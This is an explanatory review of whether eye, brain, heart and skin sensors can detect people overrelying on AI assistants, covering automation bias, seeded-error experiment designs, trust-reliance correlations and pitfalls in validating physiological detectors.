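# Whether physiological measures can detect overreliance on AI assistants

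## What overreliance is and what sensors can record

Overreliance on an AI assistant means accepting its output when it is wrong, or not checking the output when it should be checked. Researchers studied this problem before AI assistants existed, in pilots, ship crews and factory operators who worked alongside automatic controllers. They have mostly measured it by asking people how much they trust a machine, or by watching what people do with its advice. A smaller body of work uses physiological measures, which record eye movements, brain activity, heartbeat and sweating. The researchers hope a sensor could show when a reviewer has stopped checking, so that a warning could arrive before the reviewer approves a mistake.

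*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a mistake. In the experiment, 36 people wrote small Python programs with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program file by itself. In one task, the program had to merge overlapping classes held in the same room. The experimenters had planted an error in the agent's version, which used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten became one long class. The code passed the automatic checks that came with the task, although the researchers had told everyone that those checks covered only basic functionality. Twelve people received this version, and eleven handed it in without fixing the error. On average, the twelve rated their confidence that their program met every requirement at about 4 out of 5.

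All of them wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. In the minute before a participant handed in the timetable, the glasses might have shown that their eyes never rested on the line with the comparison sign. The watch might have shown a calm pulse, but that would also fit someone who had read the line closely and misjudged it. Across all the tasks with hidden errors, neither the gaze data nor the watch data reliably predicted who would repair the error. Time spent was a better marker, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

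### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied much of the vocabulary. They define *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, and *misuse* as overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. They found that it is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. This matters for detecting overreliance because a detector that warns inattentive reviewers is itself an alarm, and people can learn to ignore it.

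*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse, in which the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. It also gives an example of disuse, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. To connect the two, they borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

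Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust in a machine. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the field's methods, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe the reverse case, where people with too much work or too little training go along with a system they distrust. On one account they cite, people hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, so two reviewers who trust an assistant equally may treat its output in opposite ways if their self-confidence differs.

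Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. In their terms, trust has poor resolution when a large change in capability barely affects it, and low temporal specificity when it follows the system's long-run record but not its moment-to-moment changes. If a coding agent gets one function right and the next one wrong, a user's trust needs fairly high resolution and temporal specificity to stay calibrated.

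Calibration depends on both the person and the machine, but physiological sensors measure only the person. Someone might feel equally relaxed and confident with an assistant that is right 999 times in 1,000 and one that is right six times in ten, though that confidence is sensible in the first case and reckless in the second. A recording of the body alone can't distinguish the two cases, so anyone building a sensor also needs a record of the assistant's accuracy.

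### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, add that people may then ignore even correct information that contradicts the machine. This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as the eleven participants did when they handed in the agent's timetable code. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. One example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See describe. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

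Commission and omission errors can be hard to separate in work with AI assistants. The coding agent offered a wrong solution, and the automatic checks then passed it without a warning. One participant explained afterwards that when the test cases and the checks had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". This is a commission error if the participant was relying on the agent's solution, and an omission error if they were relying on the checks to flag a problem.

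Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers had usually treated it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They also concluded that training, instructions and working in a team do not prevent automation bias.

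The results of the coding experiment are mostly consistent with this. Although participants had heard about the limits of the checks, they left 43 of 71 hidden errors unrepaired. Skill helped but did not remove the problem, as the seven advanced programmers repaired 57% of their errors and the six beginners 17%. The share repaired also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Some of this rise may be ordinary learning, but it suggests that feedback may reduce a bias that training cannot prevent.

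### From attitude to outcome

These terms form a sequence that starts with trust, the person's attitude towards the assistant. Trust influences how much attention the person gives to checking the output. What they find, or don't find, influences whether they accept, change or reject it, and accepting it is reliance. Whether the outcome is right depends on the assistant's work as much as on the person's.

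One step can easily happen without the others. A reviewer may approve correct code without reading it. If the job called for a check, that is overreliance, even though a count of bad outcomes would not include it. A reviewer may also examine the evidence and still miss an error. In 35 of the 71 attempts with a hidden error, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants produced evidence that could have exposed it, for instance by running the program on a revealing example. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but did not understand what it meant. A sensor that measured attention perfectly would have recorded careful review in those five attempts, but the errors would still have gone through.

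For this reason, verification should be defined more narrowly than activity, as looking for evidence, independent of the machine's output, that could show the output to be wrong. In another task in the same experiment, the agent wrote code to total a member's charges, and the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should be zero. All three checks look much the same from the outside, since in each one a person types numbers and reads the result.

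### Asking, watching and recording

Kohn and colleagues sort existing measures into three families: sixteen kinds of self-report, nine behavioural measures and four physiological ones. Self-reports, which include questionnaires and ratings, are meant to measure trust as an attitude. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they comply with a recommendation, how long they take to decide and whether they verify. They capture checking and reliance directly, but they are a poor guide to trust, since a busy person may comply for lack of time. Physiological measures are supposed to track trust, or the attention that follows from it, more closely while people work.

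Researchers want an alternative to questionnaires mainly because of timing. A rating after the task comes too late to stop a mistake, and by then memory has altered the answer. A rating during the task interrupts it, which can change the task and lower performance. Li and colleagues also object that a questionnaire gives a static picture of something that changes over time, and they cite work on automated driving in which researchers estimated drivers' trust in real time from skin, heart and eye recordings.

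Ratings also depend on self-knowledge. In the interviews that preceded the coding experiment, one regular AI user said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". In the experiment, 34 of the 43 hidden errors that participants left in place came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower on the timetable task (4.1), where one of twelve participants found the error, than on the refund task (4.5), where nine of twelve did.

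Self-reports can still be useful. Another interviewee knew when checking had lapsed and blamed a lack of discipline. When Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked, instead of how confident they felt, the answers were somewhat informative, averaging 4.1 when people had caught the hidden error and 3.5 when they had missed it. Kohn and colleagues also describe very short ratings in which people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Researchers can repeat these dozens of times in a session. A sensor has to outperform these simple questions as well as the long questionnaires.

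### What each sensor records

An eye tracker records where a person looks. It measures fixations, the pauses when the eye rests on something, and saccades, the quick jumps between them, on a scale of milliseconds. Of all the sensors, it is the most directly connected to a single step in the sequence, attention, and Kohn and colleagues describe it as a physiological expression of monitoring. Eye tracking used to require chin rests and long calibration. The tracker can now be worn as glasses, though the coding experiment could only include people who could work without their prescription lenses. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long.

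Most eye trackers measure pupil size with the same camera that tracks gaze, so it adds no burden. The pupil widens within about a second when a task demands more effort or a person becomes aroused. It also widens when the screen gets darker. Pupil size therefore gives some indication of how hard a person is working during the check, but not of what they are checking.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes in a cap or headset, and it can track changes within milliseconds. The wearer should keep fairly still because muscle movements disturb the signal. Researchers have used EEG to detect people's surprise when a machine does something unexpected. This surprise marks the moment of noticing, which falls between attention and decision. Other researchers look for signs of trust in EEG recordings.

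Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures blood oxygen in the outer brain. A band or cap holds the light sources and detectors. Active tissue draws more oxygenated blood, but the response takes several seconds, so fNIRS is better suited to measuring brain activity over a stretch of work than during a single click. Kohn and colleagues cite its use to characterise suspicion and trust, which are at the attitude end of the sequence.

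Heart sensors are the most comfortable to use, since a watch or a chest strap is enough. They measure heart rate, which shifts within seconds, and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which researchers usually calculate over a minute or more. Both respond to stress and workload. Their link to trust is an inference from the idea that working with a trusted partner should be less stressful. Comfortable sensors can also give worse data. Dissanayake and colleagues had to discard the pulse signal from their smart glasses because it was too noisy.

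Electrodermal activity is the change in the skin's electrical conductance as a person sweats, and it follows an event by a second or more. The electrodes usually sit on the hand, where they can interfere with typing, although the non-dominant hand will work. Stress, anxiety, heavy workload and pleasant excitement all raise it. Like the heart measures, it records arousal, which may accompany any step in the sequence and is not specific to one.

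No sensor on this list can record the last step, the outcome, because that depends on whether the assistant was right. The closest measure is the EEG response to noticing an error. But a reviewer who notices an error will normally reject the output, so the reviewers of interest are those who miss it. They would not show this response, but neither would someone reviewing output without errors, so its absence can't distinguish the two cases.

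Researchers therefore have to test separately whether any of these signals tracks trust, reliance, or reliance on wrong output. To test whether a signal tracks trust, they compare it with people's ratings, or make the machine more or less reliable and see whether the signal changes accordingly. A signal that tracks reliance must differ between the occasions when people accept an output and the occasions when they do not. A signal that tracks reliance on wrong output must differ between acceptance of wrong output and acceptance of right output, which is by far the hardest test to pass. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and a reviewer accepts everything. A sensor that detects acceptance perfectly will respond 100 times, and 95 of those responses will occur when the reviewer accepts a correct answer.

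## Designing a task in which overreliance can be counted

To test whether a sensor detects overreliance, researchers need cases in which they already know who overrelied. Ordinary work rarely supplies them, because a good assistant makes few mistakes, and a mistake that a reviewer approves may go unnoticed for months. Researchers therefore plant mistakes in the assistant's output and count how often people accept them. The coding experiment with the timetable program used this method, called the seeded-error design.

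The task needs right outputs as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a person who rejected everything would look like a perfect reviewer. With both kinds, a researcher can calculate two error rates:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs the person accepts ÷ wrong outputs the person sees
- Underreliance rate = right outputs the person rejects ÷ right outputs the person sees

The agreement rate is a simpler measure, calculated by dividing the number of outputs the person accepts by the number they see, right or wrong. It doesn't require an answer key, so it is tempting to use as a measure of reliance in workplaces where the right answers are unknown.

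### Two readers who agree equally often

The agreement rate doesn't show how often a person follows wrong suggestions. In an invented example, two radiologists each read the same number of scans, 40, with an AI suggestion beside each, and 12 of the suggestions are wrong. Reader A follows 9 of the wrong suggestions and 24 of the right ones. Reader B follows 5 of the wrong suggestions and all 28 right ones. Both readers agree with the AI on 33 scans, so their agreement rates are the same even though Reader A follows four more wrong suggestions.

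| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 33/40 = 82.5% | 33/40 = 82.5% |
| Overreliance rate | 9/12 = 75% | 5/12 = 42% |
| Underreliance rate | 4/28 = 14% | 0/28 = 0% |

A sensor that detected only acceptance would respond 33 times for each reader and would not show that reader A accepts almost twice as many errors as the other. Reader A's nine wrong acceptances are too few to learn from, so most studies have to combine data from many people.

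The numbers in this example follow those in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

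Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

These figures measure accuracy and can't be read directly as overreliance rates. BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The inexperienced readers erred on about 80% of the cases with wrong suggestions, so their overreliance rate was at most about 80%. Some of those errors might also have happened without any suggestion. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these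 results with readings made without AI. The cases with right suggestions can't replace that comparison, because a right suggestion can raise a reader's accuracy.

Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A sensor trained on seeded errors might therefore detect deference to advice from any source, not just AI.

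### Asking for an answer before the advice

Researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They can then calculate the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Suppose two readers each review 40 scans. Reader A at first disagrees with the AI on 15 and switches on 8 of them, while reader B disagrees on 9 and switches on 2. Both end up agreeing with the AI on 33 scans, but their switch rates are 53% and 22%. Reader B reached the AI's answer independently on 31 of those 33 scans, so that agreement isn't reliance.

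In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used experts' unaided first answers to isolate automation bias in pathology. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. The researchers counted the cases in which an expert's first answer was right but the AI estimate and the expert's second answer were both wrong.

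This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, right advice corrected a wrong first answer. On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it, so a tool can improve average performance and still introduce new errors. Time pressure did not change the number of reversals, with 19 of the 38 occurring in the 280 judgements made under a ten-second countdown and 19 in the 280 made without one. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, a difference that a yes-or-no label would miss.

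Some of the 38 cases may not be automation bias. Experts' estimates vary when they assess the same image twice, and a change from 24% to 27% is enough to cross the cutoff. All the experts worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second, so the experiment can't show how many answers would have crossed the cutoff without AI advice.

For numerical judgements like these, researchers also use a measure called the weight of advice:

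weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues' experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. Whether that is too much reliance depends on how good the advice is. If the true figure is 38%, the pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% should have moved further.

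The 7% is a share of all judgements made with AI, including those where the AI was right and nobody could have overrelied in this sense. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) gives enough detail to show how much the choice of denominator matters. Its 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meal planning for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. The AI was wrong for 486 of the 2,160 answers. In 203 of those cases the participant's first answer had been right, and in 94 of the 203 the participant then changed to a wrong answer.

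Those 94 reversals are 46% of the correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice, 19% of all answers given with wrong advice, and 4% of all answers. The pathology study's 7% is a share of all answers, so the comparable figure here is 4%. Even that comparison is loose, because both figures also depend on how often the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people in Chen and colleagues' study changed 62 of 1,193 correct first answers (5%) to wrong ones. They can't have been following the advice in those cases, so the 5% is a rough estimate of how often people switch to a wrong answer for other reasons. Since 46% is much higher, most of those reversals were probably a response to the advice.

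*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) also counts overreliance and underreliance only when a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. This excludes people who independently make the same mistake as the AI. The drawback is that someone who has already worked out an answer has done the thinking that an overreliant person skips. People who review an assistant's code or text usually see its output first, and may overrely more than participants in these experiments.

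### How many errors to plant

Each planted error gives researchers another chance to observe overreliance, but it can also make participants more careful. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) measured this effect in 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Whenever something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could accept immediately or check against the readings first. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the students for whom this was the aid's first failure, 20.4% followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had already received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

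Ratings of trust also dropped sharply after a failure and recovered slowly. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 right diagnoses before the final wrong one made no significant difference. Someone who meets 12 errors in 40 cases, and notices some of them, may therefore be much more alert by the end than they would be at work.

Showing each person only one error, at the end of the session, is closer to real use. With this design, however, 88 people produced only 11 instances of overreliance, which is very few for training a detector. Some experimenters accept a high error rate instead. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice with serious errors planted in three cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group whose advice had no planted errors.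 A workable compromise is to recruit many people, give each of them a few errors, and record how many errors each person has already noticed.

When the AI's errors occur matters particularly for sensors, because heart rate and skin conductance drift over a session as people settle in or tire. If the early outputs are all right and the errors come later, as with the ten opening mammograms, a detector could appear to recognise overreliance when it has only learned to identify the second half of the experiment. Putting right and wrong outputs in random order prevents this.

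Difficulty can skew a detector's results in a similar way. The pathology study used a working AI's natural mistakes, which made the experiment more realistic. But an AI may make mistakes on images that are also hard for people, and a signal of mental effort would then differ on those images whether or not anyone overrelied. With planted errors, the researcher can show the same case with right advice to half the participants and wrong advice to the other half, so a difference in the signal between the two groups can't come from the case.

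### Labelling the check instead of the outcome

Researchers can label what people did before accepting an output to capture overreliance that happens to do no harm, such as approving a correct output without reading it.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, measured how thoroughly participants checked diagnoses in an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. Tank levels, flow rates and other readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. For every diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it. The verification score was the share of those readings that the participant opened before ordering a repair. The average score was 0.6, equivalent to opening three of five necessary readings.

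After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid produced a wrong one, and 74% of the 23 participants followed it. Their checking scores on the first nine faults, all diagnosed correctly, had averaged 0.49, compared with 0.89 for those who caught the error. How people checked correct diagnoses therefore helped predict who would later accept a wrong one, which is a good reason to treat unchecked acceptance as overreliance even when no harm results. A process label also provides information in every case, while an outcome label reveals overreliance only when the output is wrong.

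However, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Reichenbach and colleagues investigated this by stopping the simulation straight after the decision and asking people what they had seen. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in their experiment, six had checked incompletely and five had checked everything. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what was on the screen. The fifth could report the contradictory reading but had followed the aid anyway.

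A log of mouse clicks can't distinguish someone who reads a value attentively from someone who opens it out of habit. A sensor might, if it could show whether the person was processing the information. But the labels have to come from a different source than the sensor's signal. If an eye tracker's data determine which checks count as complete, a detector that uses the same eye tracker will predict those labels well. Labels based on click logs, questions after the decision or accepted errors avoid this circularity.

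### When skipping a check is sensible

Bahner and colleagues based their verification score on a normative model by Moray and Inagaki, who argue that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how much checking would have been right. A person with several tasks can't watch all of them at once, so even someone who divided their attention perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a machine failed. A missed failure alone therefore doesn't prove complacency.

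For a single output, a small calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from accepting an error, and *c* the cost of the check. If people never reject a right output by mistake, checking pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that slips through takes 120 minutes to repair. If 30% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 120 = 28.8 minutes of repair, far more than the 5 minutes it takes, so skipping it is overreliance. If only 2% are wrong, it saves 1.9 minutes, and the reviewer does better to skip it. The break-even error rate is about 5%. But if a missed error takes 1,000 minutes to repair, a check saves 16 minutes even at an error rate of 2%, and skipping it is overreliance again.

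A researcher who wants to label unchecked acceptance as overreliance has to decide in advance what participants stand to gain or lose, and tell them. The stakes in many experiments are tiny. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, paid participants an extra ten cents for each correct final answer. Someone who skips a check when ten cents is at stake may check when a patient's treatment depends on the result.

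Whether people should check a machine less as it becomes more reliable depends on the task, so the right amount of checking has to be worked out separately for each one. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation.

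### How well a trust rating predicts reliance

Short trust ratings, which a sensor has to outperform, seem to do very well in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. Sixty laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

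The researchers then tested whether each rating predicted what the person did on the next problem. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Trust correlated less strongly with overreliance, from 0.50 to 0.78. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

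These correlations describe averages, because the researchers pooled all the participants' decisions, grouped them by trust level, and correlated trust level with each group's switch rate. Averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions, but a detector has to predict each one.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time when their trust is 0, rising by four percentage points per point of trust to 70% at 10. The eleven averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if every trust level is equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions to switch is only about 0.25. Someone who predicted a switch only when trust was above 5 would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

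Pooling data from different people can exaggerate the link further. If one participant always rates their trust at 9 and usually switches, and another always rates it at 3 and seldom does, their combined data will show a strong correlation even though neither person's rating ever changes. An employer could use these ratings to find out who tends to rely on the AI, but a detector couldn't use them to time interruptions for either person.

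Comparisons across people give much lower figures. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation (how often they used it or agreed with it). The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. Patton and Wickens's review *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024) also found a low average correlation. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes the relationship as generally positive but very variable in strength.

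The two sets of results are compatible. Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at disagreements, where trust can most affect the decision, and they asked about trust just before each decision. Patton's measure of dependence includes many cases where people would have agreed with the machine anyway. Neither set shows that a trust rating can identify when a particular person is about to accept a wrong answer.

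Trust may be more closely related to checking than to acceptance. In Patton's review, people who trusted the automation more also looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. The average comes from only three correlations, one of them from six people, but it suggests that a signal of attention could be related to trust without predicting acceptance as well. Patton's own experiments suggest asking people about their self-confidence as well as their trust, because in a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they trusted it highly and had little confidence in themselves.

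Patton and Wickens also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Researchers often validate a sensor by changing the machine's reliability, but a signal that responds to this change may be tracking trust, while dependence may have changed much less.

To compare trust ratings and sensors fairly, researchers should therefore ask for a rating before each case and test both measures on the same individual decisions. They should also test measures based on data the computer already records. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust without asking people, using formulas based on data such as the AI's recent accuracy. In sessions not used to build the formulas, the estimates correlated with people's ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51, which the researchers judged too weak to identify moments of high or low trust. A sensor whose readings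 correlate with rated trust at 0.5 would do no better than the best of those formulas, although the formulas require someone to know whether the AI's earlier answers were right.

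## Judging the accuracy of a detector

A detector takes a sensor's signal and gives a score, or a yes-or-no answer, for each output that a person reviews. Researchers usually build one in seven steps. They record people at work, clean the recording, cut it into time windows, compute features from each window, label each window, train a classifier, and test it on windows left out of training. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples which features go with which label. Researchers' choices at every step can raise the reported accuracy above what the detector would achieve in a real workplace.

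### From recording to classifier

*A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents what it describes as the first human trust sensor to use real-time physiological measurements. Participants imagined driving a car whose detection system reported either an obstacle or a clear road. They chose to trust or distrust each report, then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The system was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

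Akash and colleagues recorded EEG and skin conductance from 48 people in the car experiment. Each person completed the two blocks one after the other, so any signal that drifts during a session would differ between the blocks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, physiological arousal fell gradually over the session. A second group in the car experiment completed the blocks in the opposite order, which would protect a classifier trained on everyone together from this drift. But Akash and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person, and each person completed the blocks in only one order.

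Cleaning the data involves deciding whose recordings to discard. Akash and colleagues dropped three people with abnormal EEG. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a workplace detector would fail for those three people, so a fair report includes the number of people excluded. The researchers also removed two EEG channels contaminated by blinks and eye movements. Without that precaution, a detector that seems to measure brain activity may be measuring eye movements instead.

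They then cut the time between each report and the participant's response into one-second windows, about 129 per person, with each window overlapping the next by half a second. If one of two neighbouring windows is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier is tested partly on data it has already learned from.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on when its measurement window ends, because a window that runs up to the decision may include the decision itself. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), the last place people looked predicted with 76% accuracy which of two images they would choose, about as well as all the gaze features together. Without the last glance, accuracy was 67.6%. A warning based on that glance would probably come too late to affect the choice.

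Akash and colleagues computed 149 features from each window, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms, and kept the few that best separated the two blocks. For their personalised detectors, they chose the features using all of a person's windows, including those they later used for testing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, show how much this can matter with a constructed example of 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise, where no classifier can really beat 50%. Choosing the features on all 60 cases gives an apparent accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% from choosing them afresh within each training set.

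This mistake is an example of leakage, in which test data influence training. Leakage is common in some fields. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, found this problem in every study that selected features, and only 22% of all the studies had at least one analysis free of leakage.

A detector learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Akash and colleagues labelled every window in the reliable block "trust" and every window in the faulty block "distrust", regardless of the participant's answers. They justified this with data from 581 people online, whose answers followed the system's reliability on average. But a participant who distrusted a report in the reliable block was still labelled as trusting it. Strictly speaking, the detector distinguishes a reliable machine from a faulty one by its effect on the user, rather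 than detecting trust or reliance.

Researchers can also use trust ratings or the outcomes of seeded errors as labels. Ratings are plentiful but can be a poor substitute for behaviour. Suppose a detector's scores correlate with trust ratings at 0.5, and trust correlates with dependence at 0.15, the average in Patton's review. If trust is the only link between the signal and the behaviour, the scores will correlate with dependence at 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in dependence. Researchers who have too few accepted errors for training can train on ratings, but they have to test on seeded errors before they can claim to detect overreliance.

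Training involves further choices, such as how many types of classifier to try and whether to smooth the output. Akash and colleagues smoothed their classifier's output over 15 consecutive windows. Smoothing helps when the label stays the same for a whole block, because the correct outputs around a stray error outweigh it. But with about 129 windows over 40 trials, 15 windows cover nearly five trials, so the smoothed output can't isolate a single decision.

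The personalised detectors averaged 79% accuracy, and a version that used the same list of features for everyone averaged 71%. Detectors using the common list averaged 73% on 12 people whose data had not been used to choose it. Even for those 12, however, each classifier had been trained on other windows of data from the same person.

### Testing on new people

Akash and colleagues tested their classifiers by splitting each person's windows at random into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. They repeated this 10,000 times with new splits, and the averages barely changed. Baygin and colleagues point out that a result can stay stable over many repetitions and still be wrong. In these tests, the classifiers labelled each window after learning from neighbouring windows in the same session, an advantage a workplace detector would not have.

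Random splits cause another problem when researchers pool data from many people, because the classifier can learn to recognise each person. Suppose ten reviewers each see ten planted errors. Five reviewers accept nine errors each, and the other five accept one each. A classifier that identified reviewers by their pulse or brain rhythms and predicted each one's usual behaviour would be right 90 times in 100. It would have learned no sign of overreliance, so it could not predict how an eleventh reviewer would behave.

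Leave-one-person-out testing removes this shortcut. Researchers train the classifier on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat the process for each participant. *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026) compared this method with random splits, using 623 hops by 72 people who had had knee surgery. The classifiers used the movement to predict whether a person was afraid of another injury. One type scored 91% with random splits and 66% with leave-one-person-out testing. Each person's label was the same for every hop, so with random splits a classifier could get the label right by recognising the person.

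Random splits are widespread in EEG research. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 studies that used deep learning to identify disorders. Most had split their data by recording segment instead of by person. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) reports an extreme case in which classifiers on six datasets scored between 69% and 100% on new windows from recordings they had trained on, but only at chance level on new people.

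The effect of the split is sometimes small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a collection of blood-flow recordings from 23 tasks, tested classifiers on people whose data had also been used in training. Average accuracy was 59.9% when training and test trials were mixed in time and 58.6% when they came from separate stretches of time. Four tasks accounted for most of the drop.

The right test also depends on how an employer plans to use the detector. If it will monitor new staff immediately, leave-one-person-out testing is appropriate. If each reviewer will first spend some days calibrating it, researchers should train it on data from that reviewer's earlier days and test it on data from later ones. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion detection from pulse signals in daily life, includes a test of this kind.

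Neither method makes up for a small sample. Baygin and colleagues note that 600 EEG windows from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases when the claim is about new people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites research on clinical speech recordings in which smaller studies reported higher accuracy. Accuracy varies more in small samples, and high accuracies are probably more likely to be published.

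### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. For a detector of overreliance, the positive cases are the wrong outputs that people accept.

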